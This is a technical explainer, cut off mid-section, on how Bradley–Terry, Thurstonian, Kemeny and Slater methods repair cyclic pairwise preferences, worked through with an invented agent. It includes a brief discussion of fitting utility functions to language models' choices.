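# Fitting utility functions to intransitive choices as a model of preference repair

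## What does it mean to repair intransitive choices?

A utility function assigns a number to each option an agent might choose, with higher numbers for the options the agent prefers. Economists and decision theorists use these functions to summarise an agent's choices and predict new ones. If an agent chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, its choices form a preference cycle, and no utility function can match all three. Repairing the choices means replacing them with a consistent ordering or utility function, which requires changing at least one of them. Statisticians, psychologists and voting theorists have devised methods that differ in which choices they change and by how much.

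### Preference relations and ordinal utility

The formal theory starts from a relation between pairs of options, read as "at least as good as". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses this relation to define strict preference and indifference. An agent strictly prefers A to B if A is at least as good as B and B is not at least as good as A. The agent is indifferent between them if each is at least as good as the other. Philosophers often call "at least as good as" the weak preference relation, but in the study of repair, a weak preference is one that the agent acts on only a little more than half the time, either because it is slight or because it is noisy.

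Such a relation is an ordering if it is complete and transitive. It is complete if, of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. It is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. For a finite set of options, a utility function can represent the preferences if and only if both conditions hold, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains. The function is ordinal, meaning that only the order of its values matters. Utilities of 100, 2 and 1 represent the ordering A, B, C just as well as utilities of 3, 2 and 1.

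A three-option cycle violates transitivity, and the proof that no utility function represents it takes two lines:

- Suppose a function u matches the cycle. Then u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A).
- Chaining the inequalities gives u(A) > u(A), which is false of every number.

An experiment can easily secure completeness by making the subject pick one option from every pair. But philosophers doubt that a rational agent must be able to compare, say, two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. A forced choice produces an answer whether or not the subject had a view, so it can't show whether the subject was able to compare the options.

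People disagree about whether a cycle of preferences is a fault. The best-known argument that it is one concerns a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for any swap she prefers. She walks into a shop with A, pays to exchange it for C, then pays to exchange C for B and B for A. She now has the stamp she came with and thirty cents less. The argument assumes that a preferred swap is always worth some payment to her, however many she has already made, and critics can reject that assumption. Cycles can also arise from comparisons that each look sensible. Someone choosing between boxes of Christmas ornaments might prefer box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, and find the other two colours equally attractive each time. Anyone who fits a utility function to such choices is assuming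 that preferences should be transitive, whether or not they realise it.

### From single choices to choice probabilities

A person offered the same two options twice may choose differently the second time. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, considered several ways of handling this. One was to count every reversal as a sign of indifference, but they thought this would probably make indifference "all-pervasive". They instead based their theory on choice probabilities. In an experiment, a choice probability is the share of repeated trials in which the agent chooses one option of a pair over the other. A share above one half counts as a preference for that option, and a share of exactly one half counts as indifference.

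It often helps to convert a choice probability p into log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Log-odds are zero at indifference and grow without limit as p approaches 1.

Take an invented agent that faces each pair from A, B and C in 20 trials. (The psychologist Amos Tversky used the same number per pair in his 1969 experiment on intransitive choices between gambles, which Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, re-examine.) The agent chooses as follows:

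| Preference | Trials | Choice probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 2.197 |
| B over C | 16 of 20 | 0.80 | 1.386 |
| C over A | 11 of 20 | 0.55 | 0.201 |

The agent's preference for C over A is weak. It would have reversed if C had won two fewer times. It also completes the cycle, since the agent's other choices give the order A, B, C.

The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a score on a single scale and sets the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal to the difference between their scores. Log-odds are convenient here because they add along a chain of options. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) show in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that the model can be derived by requiring log-odds to add in this way. For the invented agent, the chain from A through B to C gives 2.197 + 1.386 = 3.583, or odds of 36 to 1, so A should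 beat C about 97 times in 100. A actually beat C in 9 of 20 trials, which is log-odds of −0.201, so no three scores can produce all of these numbers.

Davidson and Marschak defined two versions of transitivity for choice probabilities, and both remain standard. They apply when A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that A then beat C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that the probability of A beating C be at least as high as the larger of the other two probabilities.

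With three options, the weak condition can be checked by comparing A against B, B against C, and C against A. Ties aside, the condition holds unless the probabilities of choosing the first option in each pair are all above one half or all below it. The invented agent's probabilities are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.55, so it fails the weak condition and therefore the strong one too. It would have satisfied the weak condition if it had chosen C over A in no more than nine of the 20 trials, and the strong condition if it had done so in no more than two, since the strong condition requires it to choose A over C at least 90% of the time.

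The strong condition matters because every standard model in which choice depends only on the difference between two scores obeys it. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives rock–paper–scissors as a simple example of choices that such models cannot reproduce. One can still fit such a model to these choices, but it will get at least one of them wrong.

An agent that switches between several consistent rankings can also fail the weak condition, so failing it does not prove that the agent held a cyclic preference at any one moment. Regenwetter and colleagues distinguish preferences that vary over time from preferences that are logically inconsistent.

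### What a repair can keep of a preference

Each of the six ways to order A, B and C contradicts at least one of the invented agent's majority choices. A repair can keep a preference in more than one sense, so the preference for C over A may not be entirely lost even if a method returns the order A, B, C.

A repair can keep the direction of a preference, meaning which option is preferred. Ranking the options A, B, C reverses the preference for C over A but keeps the preferences for A over B and B over C.

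A repair can keep a preference's direction, which is the option the agent favors, and its strength, which is the distance from indifference. If the agent chose A over B 90% of the time and the fitted model predicts 80%, the repair has kept the direction but lost some of the strength. Preserving a preference means keeping both, flattening it means keeping the direction but reducing the strength, and reversing it means changing the direction.

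Finally, a preference can influence the final ordering, or the scores behind it, even when the ordering contradicts it. A Bradley–Terry fit to the example ranks A above C, but the 11 choices of C over A pull the two scores closer together. A method that discards the preference returns the same order as if the agent had never compared C with A. We can test for influence by changing the preference, rerunning the method and checking whether the ordering or scores change.

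An ordinal utility function records only the direction of a preference, not how strong it is. To measure strength, decision theorists usually use gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a traveller who likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and who is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility is then three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

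Choice probabilities can also be used to estimate distances in utility, but they measure how reliably the agent chooses, which can differ from how much the agent has at stake. Davidson and Marschak recognized this problem. A person who always takes six cents over five cents, and always takes $5,000 over nothing, has the same choice probability in both cases. Read literally, this would make the two differences in utility equal, which they called "intuitively absurd". Their theory therefore excluded choices that never vary. Some of the problem remains when choices do vary, because an agent may choose one option over another with probability 0.98 when little is at stake.

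### Weak preferences and weak terms

A weak preference concerns one pair of options. It is easy to confuse with a weak term, which is a consideration with a small weight in a utility function, such as a slight concern for human welfare. A weak term contributes to every option's score, and its effect on a particular choice depends on what else differs between the two options.

Suppose an agent's utility is 5 × profit + 0.2 × welfare, and the log-odds of its choices equal differences in utility. A unit of profit then has 25 times the weight of a unit of welfare. If two plans have equal profit but one provides 20 more units of welfare, their utilities differ by 0.2 × 20 = 4, and the agent chooses the plan with more welfare about 98% of the time, so the weak term produces a strong preference. If instead one plan has one more unit of profit and 24 fewer units of welfare, its utility is higher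 by 5 − 4.8 = 0.2, and the agent chooses it about 55% of the time. This preference is weak even though the profit term keeps its full weight. We therefore can't infer how a repair affects weak terms from how it affects weak preferences.

### Where the methods come from

The oldest method comes from voting theory. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet treated votes as fallible judgments about a true ranking and proposed deleting the comparisons with the least support when majorities form a cycle. Procaccia, Singh and de Raaij (2026), in *The Epistemic Approach to Voting*, illustrate this with 13 voters who favour a over b by 8 to 5, b over c by 11 to 2 and c over a by 7 to 6. Deleting the narrow majority for c over a leaves the ranking a, b, c. In psychology, Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, observed that a person judges the same pair differently on different occasions, and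 used the proportion of judgments each way to set the distance between two items on a scale. At about the same time, Ernst Zermelo devised what became the Bradley–Terry model to rate chess players; Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. John Kemeny proposed a distance between rankings in 1959, and the Kemeny ranking is the ordering that contradicts the least total weight of pairwise preference. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, argued that Condorcet wanted a statistically correct rule for finding the most likely ranking, and Young's version of that rule selects the Kemeny ranking. In 1961 Patrick Slater suggested choosing the ordering that disagrees with the fewest observed preferences, regardless of their strength. Graph theorists know the equivalent problem as finding a minimum feedback arc set, the smallest set of pairwise preferences whose reversal removes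 every cycle.

### Why researchers now ask about AI systems

Researchers have begun to fit utilities to the choices of large language models, which can answer thousands of forced-choice questions. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which each option's utility varies from one choice to the next according to a normal distribution and the option with the higher value is chosen. They read a good fit as a sign of coherent preferences, and coherent preferences as evidence that value systems have emerged in the models "in a meaningful sense". *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports utilities fitted to seven newer models in four subject areas. These utilities predicted on average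 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit.

Other researchers doubt that a good fit is the right evidence of coherent values. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) argues that coherent values should carry over to new cases, and that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of stated preferences does not test this. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) ask a more basic question, whether any ranking exists. They imagine a model choosing between three military targets. The first strike would make civilians watch soldiers die, the second would wreck an ally's tanks, and the third would destroy a religious site. Suppose the model judges the first strike worse than the second, the second worse than the third, and the third worse than the first. Then no numbers can rank the strikes by wrongness, however good a reason the model gives for each answer.

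Some people who think about advanced AI ask whether an agent's slight concerns would survive as its preferences became consistent. A system might care a little about human welfare, act on that concern unreliably, and later settle into a single stable ordering of outcomes. The concern might keep its weight in that ordering, lose some of it, or drop out. Bradley–Terry fits, Kemeny rankings and the other methods are exact rules for turning inconsistent choices into consistent ones, so each is a possible model of that change.

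## What do Bradley–Terry and Thurstonian fits do to a cycle?

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the invented agent's choices gives the order A, B, C. The fit reverses the weak preference for C over A. It also cuts the preference for A over B from 90% to about 65%, and the preference for B over C from 80% to about 55%. All three changes occur because the fitting procedure holds fixed the number of trials each option won.

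### Estimating the scores

If s(i) is option i's Bradley–Terry score, the probability of choosing i over j is

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(j) − s(i))),

which is another way of stating that the log-odds equal the difference between the scores. To estimate the scores, statisticians usually look for the ones that would have made the observed choices most probable. If the agent chose i over j in w(i, j) trials, the log-likelihood of all its choices is the sum, over every ordered pair, of

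w(i, j) × ln P(i over j).

At the maximum, a tiny change in any one score leaves this sum unchanged. Raising s(i) increases the sum at a rate of 1 − P(i over j) for each trial in which i beat j, and decreases it at a rate of P(i over j) for each trial in which i lost to j. Setting the total to zero and rearranging gives

number of trials i won = sum over j of n(i, j) × P(i over j),

where n(i, j) is the number of trials between i and j. The right-hand side is the number of wins that the model predicts for i. The fitted model therefore gets every option's total wins exactly right. It can be badly wrong about individual pairs, as long as each option's errors cancel.

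### Why the fitted order is the Borda order

Suppose the agent faces every pair the same number of times. If A has a higher fitted score than B, the model predicts that A beats any third option more often than B does, and that A beats B more than half the time. A therefore has more predicted wins than B, and since predicted wins equal observed wins, A also has more observed wins. Options with equal scores likewise have equal wins, so the fitted order is the order of total wins. Ranking options by Borda score, which is an option's average choice probability against the others, gives the same order.

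For the invented agent, A won 18 trials against B and 9 against C, for a total of 27. B won 18 in total and C won 15. Dividing by the 20 trials per pair gives Borda totals of 1.35, 0.90 and 0.75, so the order is A, B, C.

The totals also fix how far each probability must move. Suppose the fit lowers the probability of A over B by d. To keep A's total the same, the probability of C over A must also fall by d. To keep C's total the same, the probability of B over C must then fall by d too. The three fitted probabilities are therefore 0.90 − d, 0.80 − d and 0.55 − d. Their log-odds must sum to zero because score differences cancel around a loop, so d is about 0.248.

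| Preference | Observed | Fitted | Change in log-odds | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.90 | 0.65 | −1.57 | flattened |
| B over C | 0.80 | 0.55 | −1.18 | flattened |
| C over A | 0.55 | 0.30 | −1.04 | reversed |

The preference for C over A was only 0.05 above indifference, so losing 0.248 reverses it. The other two preferences were strong enough to keep their direction. The fitted model chooses A over C 70% of the time, which is its strongest preference, even though the agent was closest to indifferent on that pair. This follows from strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the top option to beat the bottom one at least as reliably as it beats the middle one.

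When each pair is compared equally often, the fit keeps the direction of any preference in a three-option cycle that is stronger than the cycle's average and reverses any that is weaker. This is because B's Borda total minus C's is three times the difference between the probability of B over C and the average of the three probabilities in the cycle, and the same holds for the other pairs. The average here is 0.75, and B over C is only slightly above it at 0.80. If the agent had chosen B over C in 14 trials instead of 16, the average would be about 0.72 and the fit would rank the options A, C, B. It would then reverse the 70% preference as well as the 55% one, although reversing the 55% one alone would have broken the cycle.

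Because only the totals matter, agents with very different preferences can get identical scores. A second agent might choose A over B in 13 of 20 trials, B over C in 11, and A over C in 14. These choices contain no cycle, but A, B and C still win 27, 18 and 15 trials, the same totals as for the first agent, so the fitted scores are also the same. Someone who had only the scores could not tell an agent with two strong preferences and a cycle from a consistent agent with three mild preferences.

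The match with Borda depends on estimating the scores by maximum likelihood. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, use a spectral method instead, and show that a small departure from the model can make the spectral order disagree with the Borda order. The departure needed shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of options n grows. In one spectral method, described by Fang and colleagues, a marker moves randomly between options, going from i to j with a probability proportional to how often j beats i. An option's strength is the share of time the marker spends there in the long run. For the invented agent, those shares are about 51% for A, 23% for B and 26% for C, so the spectral order is A, C, B, which reverses the agent's 80% preference for B over C. Maximum likelihood and the spectral method recover the same scores when the Bradley–Terry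 model is true of the agent, so the disagreement comes entirely from the inconsistency in its choices.

### The Thurstonian version

In a Thurstonian model, each option's utility is a normal draw and the higher draw wins. If the draws are independent and all have the same variance v, the difference between two draws is normal with variance 2v. The probability of choosing i over j is then

P(i over j) = Φ((m(i) − m(j)) / √(2v)),

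where m(i) is the mean utility of option i and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Only the gap between two numbers matters, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and the S-shaped curve that turns the gap into a probability is nearly the same. (Some Thurstonian models also let the variance differ from option to option.) Fang and colleagues place both models in one family, whose members differ only in the curve.

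Fitting the equal-variance model to the invented agent gives 0.65 for A over B, 0.55 for B over C and 0.69 for A over C, almost the same as the Bradley–Terry figures. They differ slightly because the normal curve makes a weighted sum of the errors cancel, with somewhat more weight on pairs whose fitted utilities are further apart, whereas Bradley–Terry makes predicted wins exactly equal observed wins. The weights here range only from 1.60 to 1.65, so the two fits nearly coincide. The proof that the fitted order is the Borda order does not carry over exactly to the equal-variance model, but switching to that model still does not recover the agent's strong preferences.

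### The fit as a projection

It may seem odd that the fit sacrifices so much of two strong preferences when the third was so weak. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, explain what the procedure minimises. Maximising the Bradley–Terry likelihood is equivalent to minimising the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's choice probabilities and the model's, with each pair weighted by how often the data include it. For a pair with choice probability p and fitted probability q, the divergence is

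p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The divergence is zero when q equals p, and it grows without limit if q approaches 0 or 1 while p stays in between. If some set of scores reproduces all the choice probabilities, the divergence can reach zero and the fit recovers those probabilities. Otherwise the fit is a projection, the member of the Bradley–Terry family closest to the agent's choices by this measure.

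The divergence is large when the model is confident and wrong. If the fit kept both strong preferences at full strength, with score gaps of 2.197 and 1.386, it would predict that A beats C 97% of the time. The agent chose C in 11 of the 20 trials, so the divergence on that pair alone would be 1.31. The actual fit makes moderate errors on all three pairs, with divergences of 0.17 for A and B, 0.14 for B and C, and 0.13 for A and C. These add up to about 0.43, a third of 1.31.

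A nearly even choice probability is therefore strong evidence against a large gap in scores, so the agent's choices between A and C affect the fit a great deal even though they express only a weak preference. Without those choices, the scores would match the agent's other choices exactly, at 90% and 80%. Adding 20 nearly even trials between A and C lowers the fitted probabilities to 65% and 55%.

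For a small score gap t, the Bradley–Terry probability is approximately 1/2 + t/4, so probabilities change in proportion to log-odds near indifference. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) uses this approximation to show that the fit there approaches a weighted least-squares projection of the log-odds. This projection chooses the scores whose differences have the smallest total squared distance from the observed log-odds, with each pair weighted by how often the agent faced it. The error in this approximation is of the order of the cube of the largest log-odds, so it is very accurate for weak preferences and rough for strong ones.

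### Splitting choices into scores and cycles

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, worked out the geometry of the least-squares version. They treat each option as a point in a network and each pairwise preference as a flow along the edge between two points, which could be measured in log-odds. Any set of these flows splits in exactly one way into a score part, made of differences between scores, and a cyclic part, which has no net flow into or out of any option. They call this split a Hodge decomposition. Least squares keeps the score part and discards the cyclic part.

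In a three-option cycle the split is easy to find:

- Add the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A. The total is 2.197 + 1.386 + 0.201 = 3.784. Jiang and colleagues call this sum the curl of the triangle, and it would be zero if scores could reproduce the choices.
- The cyclic part has no net flow at any option, so whatever leaves A towards B must arrive at A from C. It must therefore be the same size on all three edges, which makes it a third of the total, or 1.26.
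- Subtracting 1.26 from each preference leaves the score part. The log-odds are 0.94 for A over B, 0.12 for B over C and −1.06 for C over A.

As probabilities, these are 72% for A over B, 53% for B over C and 74% for A over C. Least squares removes the same amount of log-odds from each preference, whereas the likelihood fit removes the same amount of probability. The likelihood fit's changes in log-odds are unequal, at 1.57, 1.18 and 1.04, though they also add up to 3.78. Neither method corrects a preference less because it is strong, so a strong preference keeps its direction only because it started further from even odds.

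The squared log-odds of the two parts add up to the agent's total, so the cyclic part's share of that total is a measure of how inconsistent the agent is. For the invented agent, the cyclic part, which no set of scores can represent, accounts for 4.77 of 6.79, or 70%.

When the data cover every pair equally, an option's least-squares score is the sum of its log-odds against the others divided by the number of options. Jiang and colleagues point out that this is the Borda count when simple majorities or differences in probability replace the log-odds, so their method extends the Borda count to data with missing pairs. With n options, raising the log-odds of A over B by one unit raises A's score by 1/n and lowers B's by 1/n. The fitted gap between them grows by 2/n, which is two thirds with three options and a fiftieth with 100. With many options, the fitted preference between A and B therefore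 depends almost entirely on how each fares against the rest.

When preferences are strong, the likelihood fit does not recover the score part exactly. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) note in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* that even a perfectly balanced design cannot guarantee exact recovery from win–loss data, because the projection happens after the S-shaped curve has turned the log-odds into probabilities. The likelihood fit and the score part can even rank the options differently. If the invented agent had chosen B over C in 15 trials instead of 16, B would have 17 wins to C's 16, and the likelihood fit would still rank B above C. But the log-odds of B over C would be 1.10, less than each preference's 1.17 share of the cyclic total, so the score part would rank C above B.

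This also affects attempts to measure inconsistency. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (Spearing, Tawn and colleagues, 2023) defines the intransitivity of a pair as the distance in log-odds between its actual probability and the Bradley–Terry probability. Okahara and colleagues object that the inconsistency has already distorted the fit used as the baseline. For the invented agent, the distance from the likelihood fit is 1.5 times as large for A and B as for A and C, although the cyclic part is the same size for both pairs.

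Jiang and colleagues use the size of the cyclic part to judge which placements in a ranking are reliable. They divide the average cyclic flow around a triangle by the score gap between two of its members, and treat a ratio above 1 as a warning. In Netflix data, two triangles gave ratios of 3.6 and 4.1 for the films *Witness* and *October Sky*, and different ranking methods ordered the two films differently. For the invented agent, the ratio for B and C is about 10. The fit places B above C, but a slightly different method, or one or two changed choices, would reverse that order.

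### Reversals without a preference cycle

Xing proves that scores can reproduce a set of choice probabilities if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of compared options. If scores reproduce the probabilities, each pair's log-odds equal the difference between its scores, and these differences cancel around a cycle. Conversely, if every cycle sums to zero, all paths from an option to a fixed reference option have the same sum of log-odds. Using that sum as the option's score, and zero as the reference's, reproduces the probabilities for every pair.

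The test depends on the sizes of preferences as well as their directions, so an agent can fail it without having a preference cycle. Suppose the invented agent had chosen A over C in 11 trials, instead of C over A. Its majority choices would then follow the order A, B, C, and an ordinal utility function could represent them all. Removing the cycle would change the Bradley–Terry fit only slightly. The fit would still lower the preference for A over B from 90% to 69%, because the agent's choices between A and B and between B and C imply that it would choose A over C 97% of the time, and it does so only 55% of the time.

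Xing constructs a case in which the fit goes further and reverses a preference that was never part of a cycle. Let ε be a small positive number, and let the log-odds be ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C. Every majority agrees with the order A, B, C. Set C's score to zero and call the other two scores x and y. Near indifference, each option's fitted log-odds must add up to the same total as its observed log-odds:

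- For A, (x − y) + x = ε + ε, so 2x − y = 2ε.
- For B, (y − x) + y = −ε + 5ε, so 2y − x = 4ε.

The solution is x = 8ε/3 for A and y = 10ε/3 for B, so the fit ranks B first even though A beats both other options. Xing confirms that B still ranks first at ε = 0.4, where the exact probabilities are about 60%, 60% and 88%.

If A beats B and C in 12 of 20 trials each, and B beats C in 18 of 20, then A has 24 wins and B has 26, because B's large margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can rank B above A in cases like this. As Jiang and colleagues note, it guarantees only that an option that beats every other will rank above one that loses to every other.

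This case is more awkward for a model of repair than the cycle is. The agent's preferences were already an ordering, and an ordinal utility function could have represented them without reversing any of them. The fit reverses one because it is also fitted to how reliably the agent chooses, and no scores can match that reliability here. Xing's numbers are for an evaluator who attends to some pairs more closely than others, but any other source of uneven reliability would give the same result.

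The size of the cyclic part varies in practice. Xing tested votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two AI models and choose the better one. After ties and rarely compared pairs were dropped, 15,001 votes remained on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the squared log-odds. Under a true Bradley–Terry model, sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and fewer than one in a hundred simulated datasets reached 4.2%. Representing the votes by scores lost 0.0034 bits per comparison, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The loss for the invented agent is about 0.21 bits, some 60 times as large.

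The Arena result shows that a cyclic part exists, but we can infer little from it about any one person. The votes pool many people and many kinds of question, and pooling can create cycles even when each voter is consistent. The evidence is also weaker if ties count as half a win for each side. A cyclic part of a few per cent would distort a ranking far less than the invented agent's cyclic part does, and mostly among options with similar scores.

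### The choice of comparisons

The results so far assume that the agent faced every pair equally often. Otherwise, the fitted order can depend on how often the experimenter presented each pair.

Spearing and colleagues illustrate the effect of a Bradley–Terry fit on a cycle with three players who always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively. In a tournament where every pair meets equally often, the fit correctly gives the players equal scores, but it then predicts that each game is a coin toss, although every outcome is certain. When one pairing is more common than the other two, the fit produces an illusory ranking. For example, if rock plays scissors 20 times and the other two pairings occur 10 times each, rock wins 20 of its 30 games, paper wins 10 of 20 and scissors wins 10 of 30. The fit ranks them in that order and predicts that rock will beat paper 60% of the time, although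 rock always loses to paper.

The same thing can happen to the invented agent without any change in its choice probabilities. Suppose the experimenter offers A against C in 200 trials and the agent chooses C in 110, still 55%, while the other pairs keep 20 trials each. The likelihood fit now gives 51% for C over A, 54% for A over B and 44% for B over C, so the order changes from A, B, C to C, A, B. The fit now keeps the direction of the weak preference for C over A and instead reverses the 80% preference for B over C.

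The condition on total wins explains why. An error of one percentage point on a pair with 200 trials shifts ten times as many predicted wins as the same error on a pair with 20, so the fit changes the heavily tested pair's probability only a tenth as much. Asking about a preference more often makes the fit change it less, however weak it is, and change less-tested preferences more. Giving more weight to heavily tested pairs makes sense for estimating true scores from noisy data, since more trials give more information. But if no true scores exist, extra trials only change which compromise the procedure selects.

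Adding options can have a similar effect. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies companies that enter near-identical copies of one AI model in a public ranking. The new comparisons with each copy shift the fitted scores of every other model. If voters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, this shift comes only from chance. Hays and colleagues prove that it then changes any model's probability of ranking first by at most an amount proportional to 1/√s, where s is the number of votes per pair, so the effect fades as votes accumulate.

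With cyclic choices it does not fade. Suppose the invented agent's options also include two exact duplicates of C, and the agent treats each like C and is indifferent between the copies. A's Borda total becomes 0.90 + 3 × 0.45 = 2.25, and B's becomes 0.10 + 3 × 0.80 = 2.50. The fit now ranks B above A, even though the agent chooses A over B 90% of the time, and more data would not change that ranking. A and B are the same as before, but the agent has more options that B beats easily and A does not.

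If the agent has compared every pair, checking the triangles is enough to establish consistency, because log-odds that sum to zero around every triangle also sum to zero around longer loops. This can fail when some comparisons are missing. Jiang and colleagues give an example in which every triangle is consistent but a loop through six options is not. The likelihood fit spreads the discrepancy along that loop as it does around a triangle, so each preference in a long loop needs a smaller correction.

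### When finite scores exist

The likelihood does not always have a maximum. If A wins all its trials, raising its score always makes the data more probable, so the estimate grows without limit. According to Fang and colleagues, Ford proved in 1957 that finite scores exist if, however we divide the options into two groups, some option in each group has beaten an option in the other at least once. The scores are then unique, except that we can add the same constant to all of them.

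The invented agent easily meets this condition, since each option won at least two trials against each of the others. An agent that always chooses A over B, B over C and A over C does not, because neither B nor C ever beats A. It has no finite Bradley–Terry scores, even though its choices are perfectly consistent. Cyclic choices guarantee finite scores because they give every option some wins. If an agent always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, its scores are all equal, so the fit represents three certain preferences as indifference.

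Statisticians deal with infinite scores by regularisation, which penalises large scores. A common choice, the ridge penalty, subtracts (λ/2) × s(i)² from the log-likelihood for each option, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In Bayesian terms, this amounts to assuming in advance that scores follow a normal distribution centred on zero. The condition at the maximum becomes

observed wins of i − predicted wins of i = λ × s(i).

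Options with positive scores now have fewer predicted wins than observed wins, and options with negative scores have more. On average, the fitted preferences move towards indifference, adding to the flattening the cycle already caused. With λ = 5, the fitted probabilities for the invented agent fall from 0.65, 0.55 and 0.70 to 0.61, 0.54 and 0.65. If every pair is compared equally often, the options stay in Borda order, because a higher score still goes with more observed wins.

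The penalty matters most for preferences where the agent always makes the same choice. Suppose there are only two options, and the agent chooses A over B in all 20 trials. Without a penalty, the fitted probability of choosing A approaches 100%. With λ = 1 it is 93%, and with λ = 5 it is 81%. The agent's choices are the same in each case, so the fitted strength of its firmest preference depends on the statistician's choice of λ.

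## What do Kemeny rankings and minimum feedback arc sets do to a cycle?

A Bradley–Terry fit changes all three of the invented agent's preferences. A Kemeny ranking reverses only the weak preference for C over A, which gives the order A, B, C. A minimum feedback arc set also reverses a single preference, but it ignores strength. Reversing the agent's 90% preference counts the same as reversing its 55% one, so three orders tie.

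### Counting contradicted choices

Kemeny proposed his rule to combine several people's rankings. It picks the ranking with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to the rankings supplied, where the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they order differently (Peters, 2026, *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*). When the data are repeated choices between pairs, this total is the number of trials that a ranking contradicts.

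The order A, B, C contradicts the 2 trials in which the agent chose B over A, the 4 in which it chose C over B and the 11 in which it chose C over A. That makes 17 of the 60 trials, the fewest of any order:

| Order | Trials contradicted | Majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 17 | C over A |
| C, A, B | 27 | B over C |
| A, C, B | 29 | B over C, C over A |
| B, C, A | 31 | A over B |
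| B, A, C | 33 | A over B, C over A |
| C, B, A | 43 | A over B, B over C |

Every order contradicts at least 15 trials, because the agent chose each option at least once in every pair. Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, separates these unavoidable contradictions from those that depend on the order. Suppose the agent chose one option of a pair a times and the other b times, where a is larger. An order that follows the majority contradicts b choices, and an order that reverses it contradicts a, which equals b + (a − b). The total for any order is therefore the sum of the b values, here 15, plus the margin a − b for each majority preference it reverses. The agent's margins are 16 for A over B, 12 for B over C and 2 for C over A, so the order A, B, C, which reverses only the last of these, contradicts 15 + 2 = 17 trials.

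Minimising this total is the same problem as finding a weighted minimum feedback arc set. We can draw each option as a point and each majority preference as an arrow from the preferred option to the other. A feedback arc set contains at least one arrow from every cycle, so deleting it leaves no cycles. In any order of the options, the arrows that point backwards form such a set. Conversely, if we delete a feedback arc set, we can order the options so that all the remaining arrows point forwards, and only deleted arrows can point backwards. The feedback arc set with the smallest total margin is therefore the set of arrows that a Kemeny ranking reverses.

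In a three-option cycle, Kemeny's rule reverses only the weakest preference. A Bradley–Terry fit can reverse two. It does so if the agent chooses B over C in only 14 trials, whereas the Kemeny ranking would still be A, B, C.

If the majority preferences contain no cycle, Kemeny's rule reverses none of them, whatever the sizes of the majorities. Condorcet thought this was the right result and attacked the Borda order for failing to give it. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, recounts Condorcet's example of 81 voters, who prefer Peter to Paul by 41 to 40, Peter to Jack by 60 to 21, and Paul to Jack by 69 to 12. Peter beats both rivals, yet Paul has the higher Borda score because he beats Jack by more than Peter does. Condorcet objected that the votes comparing each man with Jack should have no bearing on whether Peter is better than Paul. The same objection applies to a Bradley–Terry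 fit, which would also put Paul first.

The drawback is that Kemeny's rule ignores small changes in a preference that it reverses. The invented agent's Kemeny ranking would be A, B, C if it had chosen C over A in anywhere from 0 to 15 of the 20 trials. At 16, the order C, A, B ties with it. At 17, C moves from last place to first, because B over C is now the weakest preference in the cycle. In a Bradley–Terry fit, each extra choice of C over A would have moved the scores a little.

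The result also depends on whether the margins are numbers of trials or shares of trials. If the agent faces A against C 200 times and still chooses C 55% of the time, the margin for C over A rises from 2 trials to 20. This is now the largest of the three margins, so the rule reverses B over C and returns C, A, B, as the Bradley–Terry fit did. With shares as weights, the margin for C over A stays at 0.10 and the order stays A, B, C. As with the Bradley–Terry fit, weighting by trial counts makes sense only if there is something true to estimate.

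### Counting reversals and ignoring strength

Slater's rule uses only the direction of each majority preference. *The Smoothed Complexity of Computing Kemeny and Slater Rankings* (Xia and Zheng, 2020) defines an order's Slater score as the number of majority preferences it reverses. The rule picks an order with the lowest score, and the preferences that order reverses form an unweighted minimum feedback arc set.

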